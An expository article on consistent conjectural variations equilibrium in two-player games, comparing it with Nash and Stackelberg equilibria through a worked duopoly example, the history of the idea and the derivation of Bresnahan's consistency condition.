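# Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium and how it differs from Nash equilibrium in two-player games

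## What do Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium assume about the other player's reply?

In a duopoly, a market with two sellers, each firm's profit depends on what both firms produce. A firm therefore has to predict how its rival will respond before it can tell whether raising its own output would increase its profit. One way to model this prediction in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium (CCVE). In a CCVE, each firm has a conjecture about how its rival would reply to any output the firm might choose. Each firm does the best it can given its conjecture, and the conjectures match how the firms actually reply.

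The idea of conjectural variations grew out of the economics of duopoly in the 1920s and 1930s, though it applies to any two players whose choices affect each other. Textbooks mostly teach two other concepts, Nash equilibrium and Stackelberg equilibrium. Both also include an assumption about how the other player will respond if one player changes their choice. This assumption is easy to overlook in Nash equilibrium, because it is that the other player won't respond at all.

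### Best responses and the two standard equilibria

In a two-player game with continuous actions, player 1 picks a number x1 and player 2 picks a number x2, each from some range, such as any output from zero upwards. Each player has a payoff function, u1(x1, x2) for player 1 and u2(x1, x2) for player 2, which turns the pair of actions into a number that the player wants to be as high as possible. (Engineers usually write a cost that the player wants to keep low. Only the sign changes.)

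Player 1's best response to x2 is the action that is best for player 1 while x2 stays where it is:

BR1(x2) = the x1 that maximises u1(x1, x2), with x2 fixed.

Player 1's best-response function gives player 1's best action for each possible value of x2. Its graph is a curve in the plane of the two actions. Player 2 has a best-response function too.

A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950, is a pair of actions (n1, n2) from which neither player gains by deviating while the other's action stays fixed. For player 1 the condition is

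u1(n1, n2) ≥ u1(x1, n2) for every x1,

and player 2 faces the same condition with the roles swapped. Each action is then a best response to the other, so the two curves cross at that point. In the inequality player 1 tries out every possible x1, and n2 is the same on both sides throughout. Player 1 tests each deviation against a rival who does not move.

The usual defence of assuming that the other player won't reply is that the players move simultaneously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), simultaneity depends on the players' information and has little to do with when they act. If a firm deciding on Tuesday cannot see what its rival decided on Monday, the two still move simultaneously, and the Tuesday firm cannot reply to a deviation by its rival.

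Stackelberg equilibrium drops that condition. One player, the leader, commits to an action first; the other, the follower, sees it and plays its best response. The leader foresees this and chooses

s1 = the x1 that maximises u1(x1, BR2(x1)),

after which the follower plays s2 = BR2(s1). Whatever x1 the leader tries out in its calculation, the follower's action now moves with it. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, describe the leader as having a conjecture about the follower's policy, meaning the function from the leader's action to the follower's, and the conjecture is correct. Only the leader has one. The follower takes the leader's action as given, just as a player in a Nash equilibrium would.

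The order of play normally determines which concept applies, with Nash used for simultaneous games and Stackelberg for hierarchical ones, as in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019). A CCVE doesn't fit neatly into either category. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) suggest thinking of a conjectural equilibrium as a "double sided Stackelberg" equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's reply into account.

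### A worked example

Take two firms that sell the same good. They choose outputs x1 and x2, the price is 12 - 0.5(x1 + x2), and each firm's cost is its output squared, divided by 4. The numbers are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Firm 1's profit is its revenue less its cost:

u1 = x1(12 - 0.5(x1 + x2)) - x1²/4 = 12x1 - 0.75x1² - 0.5x1x2.

With x2 fixed, firm 1's profit changes at the rate 12 - 1.5x1 - 0.5x2 as x1 rises. Profit peaks where that rate is zero, so firm 1's best response is BR1(x2) = 8 - x2/3. For every extra unit firm 2 produces, firm 1's best output falls by a third of a unit. The firms are alike, so at the Nash equilibrium both outputs solve x = 8 - x/3. Each firm produces 6, the price is 6, and each earns a profit of 36 - 9 = 27.

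If firm 1 leads, it replaces x2 in its profit with the follower's best response, 8 - x1/3, so its profit becomes 8x1 - (7/12)x1². This peaks at x1 = 48/7, or about 6.86, and the follower replies with about 5.71. The leader earns about 27.4 and the follower about 24.5.

Two more outcomes are useful as benchmarks. If the firms agreed to maximize their joint profit, each would produce 4.8 and earn 28.8. If each instead treated the price as beyond its control, it would increase output until its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit, here half its output) equalled the price. Each would then produce 8 and earn 16.

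| Outcome | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 6 | 6 | 6 | 27 | 27 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, firm 1 leading | 6.86 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Price equal to marginal cost | 8 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose firm 1 considers raising its output from the Nash equilibrium level of 6 to 6.86. If firm 2 stays at 6, firm 1's profit falls from 27 to about 26.4, so firm 1 keeps its output at 6. If firm 2 can see the increase and cuts its own output to 5.71, firm 1's profit rises to 27.4, so the increase is worthwhile. The two calculations use the same demand and costs and differ only in firm 2's reply.

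At 6 units each, with firm 2's output fixed, a very small increase in output leaves firm 1's profit unchanged, since firm 1 is at the top of its profit curve. But if firm 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit for each unit that firm 1 adds, the price is higher by 1/6 than it would otherwise have been, and firm 1 earns that extra 1/6 on all 6 of its units. The expected reply therefore adds 1 to firm 1's profit per unit of extra output, and as leader, firm 1 keeps expanding until the ordinary losses from overproduction offset this gain.

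The leader must be unable to change its choice. Once firm 2 has settled on 5.71, firm 1's best response is about 6.10, which would bring it 27.9, so the Stackelberg outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If firm 2 expected firm 1 to switch, it would have no reason to hold back to 5.71, so the leader's ability to commit matters as much as its foresight.

Leading raises profit by less than 2 per cent in this example, because rising marginal costs mean the follower cuts output fairly little when the leader produces more. In *Exploring Duopoly Markets with Conjectural Variations* (Julien, Musy and Saidi, 2014), marginal costs are constant, and the follower cuts output by half a unit for each unit the leader adds. The leader there produces twice as much as the follower and, by the paper's profit formula, earns an eighth more than at the Nash equilibrium.

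### Not knowing what the other will do

Firm 1 could know the demand curve and both cost functions exactly and still not know how much firm 2 will produce. This is strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other player will do, as distinct from uncertainty about payoffs or the environment. Game theorists can model uncertainty about payoffs with a Bayesian game, introduced by John Harsanyi in 1967–68, in which players assign probabilities to the possible payoffs. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this kind of uncertainty exogenous because it does not depend on what the players decide.

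Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, call strategic uncertainty endogenous because a player's decisions affect the other players' decisions, which are what the player is unsure about. In one of their examples, two controllers jointly steady a quantity that would grow by 5 per cent a step if left alone. Under the Nash policies it shrinks by only about 2 per cent a step, and a small departure by either controller can raise the costs a great deal. When the first controller instead guards against departures by the second, the quantity shrinks by more than half at each step.

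Strategic uncertainty can persist even when the payoffs become clear, as Morris and Shin (2002) show in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*. In their model, a public project succeeds only if a large enough share of people contribute. In the simplest case, each person's cost of contributing is a common amount plus a small personal difference, and people contribute if their cost is below a cut-off. A person whose cost is exactly at the cut-off regards every share of contributors, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. This remains true as the personal differences shrink towards zero and everyone comes to know everyone else's cost almost exactly.

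A Nash equilibrium leaves out doubt about what the other player will do. Each player's action is best against the action the other player does take, as if each knew it. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues note that economic theory mostly uses equilibrium concepts that assume no strategic uncertainty, while many people in laboratory experiments will give up part of their expected payoff to avoid it. Calderone and colleagues see this as a point in favour of a CCVE, which handles strategic uncertainty through the players' conjectures. That seems right only in a narrow sense, because a conjecture replaces the doubt with one definite reply, whereas a Bayesian would assign probabilities to several.

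### From Cournot's springs to the revival of the 1980s

The problem goes back to 1838, when the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two proprietors whose identical springs supply the same market. Each chooses the quantity that is best for him given the other's quantity, over which he "can have no direct influence". Cournot drew the two best-response curves and took the point where they cross as the outcome. That point is the game's Nash equilibrium, a concept Nash introduced in 1950.

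Cournot also asked why the proprietors do not stop at the point where they would jointly earn the most. He answered that either can gain by leaving it, but only for a while. With the numbers above, if both firms start at 4.8, firm 2 can move to 6.4 and earn 30.7 instead of 28.8. Firm 1, whose profit has dropped to about 25, then moves to 5.87. This cuts firm 2's profit to 27.3, below its original 28.8, and after a few more rounds both firms are close to 6. Cournot thought that only a formal agreement could hold the two firms at the more profitable point.

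In this story, each firm always acts as if the other will stay put, even though the other moves at every step. The agricultural economist Garth Hollway, in *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies* (1995), writes that Cournot's theory "postulates no reaction but generates one". He suspects that dissatisfaction with the assumption of a fixed rival led the English statistician Arthur Bowley to try something else.

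Bowley's attempt takes up only a few lines of a 1924 textbook, *The Mathematical Groundwork of Economics*. His two producers face linear demand and costs proportional to the square of output, so the worked example above is Bowley's duopoly with particular numbers. He wrote that solving a producer's problem requires knowing the rival's output as a function of the producer's own, and that this depends on "what each producer thinks the other is likely to do", but he did not say what they should think. He expected prices to oscillate unless the two combined.

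In 1933 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch named these expectations conjectural coefficients or conjectural elasticities, and contrasted them with the elasticities that describe what actually happens. A year later Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, classified duopolies by which firms lead. Two followers produce Cournot's outcome, and a leader with a follower produces the equilibrium now named after Stackelberg. He called the case of two would-be leaders Bowley's duopoly and denied that it could be stable, because each firm expects the other to follow and neither does. (If both firms in the example produced the leader's 6.86, each would earn about 23.5, less than a follower earns.) No English version appeared until von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, remarked that its leader-follower model had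 anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium, the later requirement that each player's plan remain optimal at every stage the game could reach.

In a 1936 review of Stackelberg's book, Wassily Leontief described a case the book had left out, in which two sellers both lead, each expects a definite policy from the other, and both turn out to be right. He called it "not very probable, but nevertheless theoretically significant", and it is an early form of the consistency condition. *The escape from conjectural variations* (Giocoli, 2005) follows the debate from 1924 to 1949 and finds that most neoclassical economists refused to apply the condition, partly because it demanded too much forecasting ability of firms.

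Interest in conjectural variations returned with papers by Laitner in 1980 and Bresnahan in 1981, and peaked in the first half of the 1980s. Hollway finds it plausible that rational expectations had made economists more receptive to consistent conjectures. They were used to models in which people's forecasts match what the model produces, and consistent conjectures place much the same requirement on two firms. But game theory had already displaced conjectural variations in much of oligopoly theory. Some economists then argued over whether consistent conjectures are rational at all, while others, building on Iwata's 1974 work, used conjectural variations to estimate market power from data.

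## How does a conjecture about the other's reply enter a player's choice?

A Stackelberg leader calculates its profit by substituting the follower's best response for x2. A player with a conjecture instead substitutes the reply it expects, which may differ from the actual reply. In the two-firm example, changing only the expected replies can move the firms' output from that of a cartel to that of a perfectly competitive market.

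### Putting the expected reply into the payoff

Player 1's conjecture is a function c that gives, for each x1 player 1 might choose, the x2 it expects from player 2. With the conjecture in place of x2, player 1's payoff becomes

u1(x1, c(x1)),

which depends on x1 alone. A small increase in x1 now changes the payoff both directly and through the reply. By the chain rule, the two effects sum to zero at player 1's best choice:

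∂u1/∂x1 + r1 · ∂u1/∂x2 = 0.

The direct effect, ∂u1/∂x1, is the change in player 1's payoff per unit of x1 with x2 held fixed. In a Nash equilibrium this is the only term, and each player sets its own direct effect to zero. The other term, r1 · ∂u1/∂x2, is the effect through the expected reply. Here ∂u1/∂x2 is the change in player 1's payoff per unit of x2, and r1, the conjectured slope or conjectural variation, is how much player 1 expects x2 to change for each unit it adds to x1.

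In the example, the direct effect is 12 - 1.5x1 - 0.5x2. Each unit that firm 2 adds takes 0.5 off the price of everything firm 1 sells, so ∂u1/∂x2 is -0.5x1, and the condition becomes

12 - 1.5x1 - 0.5x2 - 0.5r1x1 = 0.

At the Nash outputs of 6, the direct effect is zero. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to reply with a slope of -1/3, the reply term is +1, the gain that led the Stackelberg leader to expand. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to match its output changes unit for unit, the reply term is -3, and firm 1 wants to produce less than 6.

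Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, calls this a "self-perceived" first-order condition because the firm may be mistaken about its rival. He also explains the slope in terms of industry output. Firm 1 expects each additional unit it produces to raise industry output by 1 + r1 units, so in the example it expects the price to fall by 0.5(1 + r1).

The sign of the slope determines whether the conjecture makes competition harsher or milder. *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report by RBB Economics for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, gives the example of a firm that considers cutting its output by 100 units and expects its rival to add 60, so its conjectured slope is -0.6. The rival's increase would offset most of the cut, and the price would rise much less than if the rival kept its output unchanged, so the firm keeps its output up. A firm that expected its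 rival to cut output too would find the reduction more attractive.

The same condition applies to firms that set prices. A firm gains when its rival charges more, so ∂u1/∂x2 is now positive, and a firm that expects its rival to follow a price rise will set a higher price. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) models many sellers, each with a separate conjectured slope for every rival. A seller with positive slopes behaves as if its customers were less sensitive to price than they are when rivals' prices stay fixed. Suppose a seller would lose 10 sales if it alone raised its price by a pound, and would gain 6 if only its rival did. If it expects the rival to raise its price by half as much as it does, it expects a one-pound rise to lose it only 7 sales.

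### Conjectural variations equilibrium

Solving the first-order condition for x1 gives firm 1's reaction function,

x1 = (24 - x2)/(3 + r1).

When r1 = 0, this is the best-response function 8 - x2/3. A higher r1 makes firm 1 produce less at every level of x2. Firm 2 has a reaction function of the same form, with its own conjectured slope r2. A conjectural variations equilibrium (CVE) is a pair of outputs at which the two reaction functions cross.

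To define a CVE exactly, Julien and colleagues write each conjecture as a straight line through the equilibrium point. If the equilibrium actions are (e1, e2), player 1 expects e2 from player 2 when it plays e1 itself, and expects e2 + r1(x1 - e1) when it plays some other x1. The pair is a CVE if

u1(e1, e2) ≥ u1(x1, e2 + r1(x1 - e1)) for every x1,

and the corresponding condition holds for player 2. Unlike in the Nash condition, player 2's action moves along the conjectured line as player 1 tries out different actions.

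Because the line passes through the equilibrium, each player correctly predicts what the other does there, whatever the slope. When both firms try to be Stackelberg leaders, each predicts wrongly, because each produces 6.86 units and expects the other to produce the follower's 5.71. If the firms keep the slope of -1/3 but adjust the level of their forecasts to match each other's actual output, their reaction functions cross at about 6.55 units each. Each firm then earns about 25.0, compared with 23.5 when both produce the leader's output. Julien and colleagues find the same kind of gap with constant marginal costs. In their case, two firms that each produce a leader's output supply as much as a competitive market would, while in the CVE they supply four fifths of that.

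A CVE can still rest on mistaken beliefs, because the conjectured slope describes responses to moves that nobody makes. Calderone and colleagues say that in a CVE no player wants to deviate "according to their own beliefs". Suppose each firm conjectures a slope of 1, meaning it expects the other to match any change in its output. Their reaction functions cross at 4.8 units each, the output that maximizes joint profit. As in Cournot's story, either firm could gain by moving to 6.4 if the other stayed at 4.8. But firm 1 expects firm 2 to move to 6.4 as well, which would lower the price to 5.6 and firm 1's profit from 28.8 to 25.6, so it stays at 4.8.

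If firm 1 did move to 6.4 and firm 2 could respond, firm 2's reaction function would take it to (24 - 6.4)/4 = 4.4. Firm 1 expected its rival to add 1.6 units, and the rival would cut 0.4. Firm 1 would earn 32, more than it earns at the equilibrium, but it never makes the move and so never learns this. Menezes and Quiggin (2023), in *Competition in supply functions and conjectural variations*, study a duopoly with the same form of demand and costs, and they note that conjectures in a CVE generally fail to match the outcomes the model produces. (Other critics object that a simultaneous game leaves no room for any reply, right or wrong.)

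### From cartel to competition

When both firms have the same slope r, their outputs are equal, and the two reaction functions give

x = 12/(2 + 0.5r)

for each firm. The table lists the outcome for several slopes.

| Slope r | Reply each firm expects if it adds one unit | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival adds one unit | 4.8 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| 0.5 | Rival adds half a unit | 5.33 | 6.67 | 28.4 |
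| 0 | Rival does nothing | 6 | 6 | 27 |
| -1/3 | Rival cuts a third of a unit | 6.55 | 5.45 | 25.0 |
| -1 | Rival cuts one unit | 8 | 4 | 16 |

At r = 1, each firm expects its rival to match every change in its output. It therefore compares only outcomes in which both firms produce the same amount, so its own profit is always half the joint profit. Maximizing its own profit then leads it to choose the same output as a cartel would, without any agreement or threat. Rasmusen points out that the same result in an industry of n identical firms would require each firm to expect its rivals to add n - 1 units in total for every unit it adds.

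At r = 0, neither firm expects a reply and the outcome is the Nash equilibrium. At r = -1, each firm expects its rival to offset any change it makes in output, leaving total output and the price unchanged. It therefore takes the price as given and expands until its marginal cost equals the price, which happens at 8 units.

This is the competitive output, but Rasmusen warns against treating the belief behind it as perfect competition. In a perfectly competitive market, each firm is so small that its output hardly affects the price even if no other firm responds, so it can have a conjectured slope of zero and still be right to ignore its effect on the price. In the example, each firm supplies half the market and ignores its effect on the price only because it believes its rival will cut output to offset any increase.

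Slopes above 1 are possible too, and they make the firms more cautious than a cartel. Rasmusen imagines Britain, a small oil producer, expecting OPEC to flood the market if Britain produces more, and gives this conjecture a slope of 10. If both firms in the example conjectured a slope of 10, each would produce only 1.71 units and earn 16.9, little more than under competition.

The two firms' conjectured slopes can differ. If firm 1's is -1/3 and firm 2's is zero, the reaction functions cross where firm 1 produces 6.86 and firm 2 produces 5.71, which are the Stackelberg outputs with firm 1 leading. Firm 1 only has to believe that firm 2 will cut its output when firm 1 raises its own, and doesn't need to move first.

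### Why a free slope predicts so little

One formula can reproduce many textbook cases, which is useful for teaching but also a serious weakness. For any output x, if both firms produce it, the slope r = 24/x - 4 makes that outcome a CVE. Outputs of 5 need a slope of 0.8, and outputs of 7 need one of about -0.57. Unequal outputs are just as easy to explain. If firm 1 produces 3 and firm 2 produces 7, slopes of 8/3 for firm 1 and zero for firm 2 make that outcome a CVE.

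The remaining restriction is that the first-order condition must give a firm's highest expected profit, not its lowest. In the example, this requires a slope above -1.5, which a firm has exactly when it makes a profit. So every pair of outputs at which both firms make a profit is a CVE for some pair of conjectures.

Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025), in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, state the problem more generally, citing earlier work by Figuières and colleagues that for any given point, one can find conjectures that make it a CVE. They add that this includes points the players would be better off at but would otherwise abandon, such as the cartel output above. If two firms produce 4.8 units each, one can always say that each expected the other to match it, but this explanation has no independent support because the slope was chosen to fit the outputs.

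The model makes predictions only when r is set independently of the outcome. In Rasmusen's words, a player holds its belief "for reasons outside the model". Theorists mostly tried to explain the belief within the model by requiring consistency, which means that the conjectured slope must match the slope of the other player's reaction function. Empirical economists instead estimated r from market data. They often rescale it as a conduct parameter, which for two identical firms is (1 + r)/2. This parameter ranges from 0 under perfect competition to 1 when firms maximize joint profit.

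An economist who doesn't know the firms' costs may be unable to infer r from prices and quantities alone. In the example, firms with r = 0 and a marginal cost of half their output produce 6 units each. Firms with r = -1 and a marginal cost equal to their output would also produce 6, and price and output would still be the same in both cases after a parallel shift in demand. The outputs differ if the demand curve becomes steeper but still passes through the old price and quantity. With a price of 18 - (x1 + x2), the firms with r = -1 stay at 6, while those with r = 0 cut output to 5.14. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, prove that economists can recover the conduct parameter and marginal cost only if demand varies in this way, with its slope and height changing together.

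Even a well-identified estimate can be hard to interpret. Reiss and Wolak, in a passage from *Structural Econometric Modeling* (2007) quoted by Menezes and Quiggin, object that the parameter has no satisfactory economic meaning outside a few special cases such as monopoly, Cournot and perfect competition. For example, an estimate of r = -0.4 places an industry between Cournot and perfect competition without identifying any behaviour that would put it there. RBB Economics still see some use in knowing which side of the Cournot benchmark an industry falls on, but the estimate can mislead about that too if the firms' behaviour doesn't fit the model. Matsumura and Otani cite Kenneth Corts's 1999 argument that the estimated conduct parameter can differ from 1 when firms sustain the cartel output through repeated play.

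## When is a conjecture consistent?

Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, proposed a consistency condition that can often determine the conjectured slopes from the game itself. Under this condition, as Martin Perry put it a year later, a firm's conjectured slope is consistent if it is "equivalent to the derivative of the other firm's reaction function" at equilibrium (quoted in Holt, 1982, *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*).

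Checking whether conjectures are consistent requires solving for the slopes of both firms' reaction functions together, because each firm's reaction function depends on its own conjecture. Firm 1's conjecture has to match firm 2's behaviour, which depends on firm 2's conjecture, and that conjecture has to match firm 1's behaviour.

### Deriving the condition

Firm 2 chooses its output to satisfy its own first-order condition,

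∂u2/∂x2 + r2 · ∂u2/∂x1 = 0.

Suppose x1 now rises slightly. Both terms change, and firm 2 adjusts x2 until they sum to zero again. Write A for ∂²u2/∂x2², B for ∂²u2/∂x1∂x2 and D for ∂²u2/∂x1². Differentiating the condition gives

(B + r2D) dx1 + (A + r2B) dx2 = 0,

so the slope of firm 2's reaction function is dx2/dx1 = -(B + r2D)/(A + r2B). Bresnahan's condition sets firm 1's conjectured slope equal to it:

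r1 = -(B + r2D)/(A + r2B).

A matching equation, with firm 1's payoff in place of firm 2's, determines r2. The calculation treats r2 as a constant, as Holt does. If firm 2 conjectured a curved reply, r2 would vary with x2, and the curvature would also affect the slope of firm 2's reaction function.

In the two-firm example, firm 2's marginal profit falls by 1.5 for each unit it adds and by 0.5 for each unit firm 1 adds, so A is -1.5 and B is -0.5. D is zero because firm 2's profit changes at a constant rate as x1 rises. The condition becomes

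r1 = -0.5/(1.5 + 0.5r2),

and the same equation holds with the firms swapped. Only equal slopes solve both equations. Writing r for the common slope and rearranging gives

r² + 3r + 1 = 0,

which has the roots -0.382 and -2.618.

The table compares several conjectures with the replies that firms holding them would actually make.

| Slope both firms conjecture | Slope of each firm's actual reaction function | Output of each firm |
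|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.25 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | -0.286 | 5.33 |
| 0 | -0.333 | 6 |
| -0.333 | -0.375 | 6.55 |
| -0.382 | -0.382 | 6.63 |
| -1 | -0.5 | 8 |

The actual slopes vary much less than the conjectured ones. Whatever these firms believe, each would cut its output by a quarter to half a unit if its rival produced one more.

In the row for -1/3, the conjecture is close to the reaction function's actual slope of -0.375. Each firm expects the other to play its best response, as a Stackelberg leader does. That would be correct if the rival expected no reply to its own changes in output. But the rival also expects its competitor to cut output when it expands, so it expects its marginal profit to fall more slowly, and it adjusts its output by more than a Stackelberg follower would.

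A conjecture of -0.382 is consistent in this example. Firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 9.17 - 0.382x1, which is also firm 2's reaction function. In the resulting CCVE, each firm produces about 6.63 units, the price is about 5.37 and each firm earns about 24.6. If firm 1 moved to 8 units, it would expect its own profit to fall to 23.6 and firm 2's output to drop to 6.11, which is the output firm 2's reaction function gives. In the cartel outcome, by contrast, firm 1 kept its output unchanged because it mispredicted firm 2's response.

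The other root, -2.618, doesn't give an equilibrium because it is below the limit of -1.5. A firm with this conjecture expects total output to fall as it expands, raising the price by about 0.81 for each unit it adds. Its marginal cost rises more slowly, so it would want to expand indefinitely.

How far a rival offsets a change depends on its costs. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, study a duopoly with linear demand and quadratic costs, which includes the example as a special case. Let k be the rate at which marginal cost rises with a firm's output, divided by the rate at which the price falls. The consistent slope is then

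r = -(1 + k/2) + ½√(k² + 4k).

In the example, k is 1. If k were 4, marginal cost would rise four times as fast, so the rival would find it expensive to fill a gap in supply, and the consistent slope would be only -0.17. If k were 0.1, the slope would be -0.73. The slope is negative for every finite k and reaches -1 when marginal cost is constant (k = 0).

### Two firms with no costs

In that limiting case, with the demand curve from the example and no production costs, firm 1's reaction function is x1 = (24 - x2)/(2 + r1). The consistent slope therefore solves r² + 2r + 1 = 0, whose only solution is -1. Holt works through this case and later chose it for a laboratory test because the consistent prediction is so far from the Nash equilibrium, where each firm produces 8 units and the price is 4.

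With slopes of -1, the reaction functions are x1 = 24 - x2 and x2 = 24 - x1. These are the same line, so any outputs that sum to 24 satisfy both, such as 12 and 12 or 20 and 4. The price is zero in every case.

The firms' beliefs lead them to behave in ways that make those beliefs true. Suppose both firms produce 12 and firm 1 cuts back to 10. If firm 2 stayed at 12, the price would rise to 1. But with a conjectured slope of -1, firm 2 takes the price as given, so it expands until the price is back at zero, which happens when it produces 14. Firm 1's cut therefore has no effect on the price, as firm 1 expected.

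Holt notes that the result holds more widely. If demand is linear and the firms sell identical goods with the same constant average cost, the price in a consistent equilibrium equals that cost. This holds for two or more firms, whether they choose prices or quantities.

However, each firm's choice is only weakly optimal. Firm 1 expects a price of zero whatever it produces, so it expects the same profit from 12 units as from 5 or none. For quadratic games, Calderone and colleagues require a player's expected cost to curve strictly upwards around its choice, which means expected profit must curve strictly downwards. Here the curvature is zero, so the case falls outside their definition. The case is also fragile, because if marginal cost rises even a hundredth as fast as the price falls, Dixon and Somma's formula gives a slope of about -0.90, and the equilibrium is a single pair of outputs,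 about 11.4 each.

### What does a firm react to?

Bresnahan's condition compares a conjecture with a reaction function, but Hollway objects that a firm with a conjecture has no reaction function. Suppose firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 9.17 - 0.382x1. If firm 1 substitutes this for x2 everywhere in its profit function, x2 disappears, and the first-order condition gives a single output, 6.63, instead of a reaction function. The derivation above produces a reaction function only because it uses the conjecture for the slope and keeps the rival's actual output everywhere else.

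Hollway considers it counter-intuitive to substitute a constraint in some places but not others, and traces differences between otherwise identical models to this practice. He prefers to shift demand or costs, let all the outputs adjust, and compare the conjectures with how the outputs move together. He argues that firms see this joint movement and take it for cause and effect, and that they are right to do so only in a consistent equilibrium.

 

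Both ways of substituting give the same outputs once the conjectures are given, but the choice affects which conjectures count as consistent, because consistency depends on what a firm would do away from the equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues restate a definition from *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, a textbook by Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder. Under this definition, a player considers what to do if the other's action shifts to a new value, and expects the other to move from that value along the conjectured slope. Applied literally to the two firms, the definition gives reactions a slope of -0.5/(1.5 + r), so the consistent slopes are -0.5 and -1, with outputs of 6.86 and 8 respectively.

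But the equations that Chasnov and colleagues later solve have Bresnahan's form, and for the same two firms they give -0.382. The two calculations differ in whether a firm reacts to its rival's initial or final output. Bresnahan's condition uses the final output, which is also the one a firm could observe in the market.

### Payoffs, actions, slopes and whole functions

Consistency can require more or less than a correct slope. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) begins with the weakest requirement, that each player's expected payoff at the equilibrium equals the payoff it receives. A player that saw only its own payoff would then have no sign that its conjecture was wrong. In the two-firm market, a firm that meets this requirement also predicts its rival's output correctly, because it can work out the price from its profit and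 its rival's output from the price. With three firms, a firm can meet the requirement and still be wrong about both rivals. If it expects 5 units from one and 7 from the other, it gets the price it expected when each produces 6.

A stronger requirement is that the conjecture predicts the other player's action at the equilibrium. Every CVE meets it, because the conjectured line passes through the equilibrium point. Morri and colleagues use this grade to design conjectures that lead players to better outcomes. In one of their examples, two people draw on a common stock of size K, and each one's payoff is

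ln(xi) + ln(K - x1 - x2),

so each values both what it takes and what is left. At the Nash equilibrium each takes K/3, although both would be better off taking K/4. If a coordinator persuades each of them that the other will always take the same amount as it does, each chooses K/4, and each correctly predicts what the other takes.

The conjectured slope of 1 is still wrong, because the reaction function shows that a person with this belief would take a third of a unit less for every extra unit the other took. If the slope must also be right, no equilibrium with straight-line conjectures exists. The only consistent slope in this game is -1, which means that each person expects the other to take any units they leave. Neither then has any reason to leave anything, so each always wants to take more.

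A firm could correctly expect its rival to cut 0.382 units for each unit the firm itself adds and still misjudge how much the rival produces to begin with, so being right about the slope doesn't guarantee being right about the action. Morri and colleagues therefore add the slope requirement to one of the other requirements.

The most demanding version requires the conjecture to match the other player's entire reaction function. In the running example this adds no requirement, since two straight lines with the same slope that share a point are the same line. When reaction functions are curved, a straight-line conjecture that matches the action and slope at equilibrium is reliable for small moves but can be wrong for large ones. Suppose each firm's cost is its output cubed, divided by 24, with demand unchanged. Straight-line conjectures with a slope of about -0.216 then match both action and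 slope when each firm produces 5.70. But if firm 1 shut down, its conjecture would predict that firm 2 produces 6.93, while firm 2's reaction function gives 6.86.

Matching whole functions is realistic only with two players, as Kalashnikov et al. point out in *On the Consistency of Conjectural Variations as the Solution*. With three firms, there are three reaction functions but six conjectures, because each firm has a conjecture about each of its two rivals.

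The table applies the four requirements to three outcomes of the running example.

| What the conjecture must get right | Cartel outputs, slope 1 | Nash outputs, slope 0 | Outputs of 6.63, slope -0.382 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own payoff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other's action at the equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The slope of the other's reaction function there | No | No | Yes |
| The other's whole reaction function | No | No | Yes |

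Papers use conflicting names for these grades. Morri and colleagues call a conjecture "first order" consistent if it gets the action right, and "second order" consistent if it gets the slope right. Chasnov and colleagues, following Başar and Olsder, use "first-order" for the slope, because a straight line is the first-order approximation to a curve. Calderone and colleagues use "first-order CCVE" for a solution of the first-order conditions, which may be a worst choice instead of a best one, like the root of -2.618.

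### Is a Nash equilibrium consistent?

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's conjecture about the other's action is a constant. Whether such a conjecture is consistent depends on the grade of consistency required, and published answers conflict.

Calderone and colleagues define a CCVE as a pair of actions and a pair of conjectures such that each action is optimal given the player's conjecture, and each conjecture correctly predicts the other player's action at that point. The definition doesn't mention slopes. The Nash equilibrium qualifies because each firm produces 6, correctly expects the other to produce 6, and has chosen its best output given that expectation. The cartel outcome and every other CVE also qualify, so the definition, taken literally, doesn't exclude any of the outcomes that consistency was meant to rule out.

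A similar problem had already come up with the more general definition of consistency that Bresnahan published in 1983. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows by a simple construction that every outcome satisfies that definition.

Calderone and colleagues give a second condition, which they describe as equivalent to their definition when costs are jointly strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped in the two actions together. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce c1(x2) when firm 2 produces x2, then firm 1's first-order condition must hold at x1 = c1(x2) for every x2, and likewise for firm 2. This means each firm's conjecture must match the other firm's whole reaction function.

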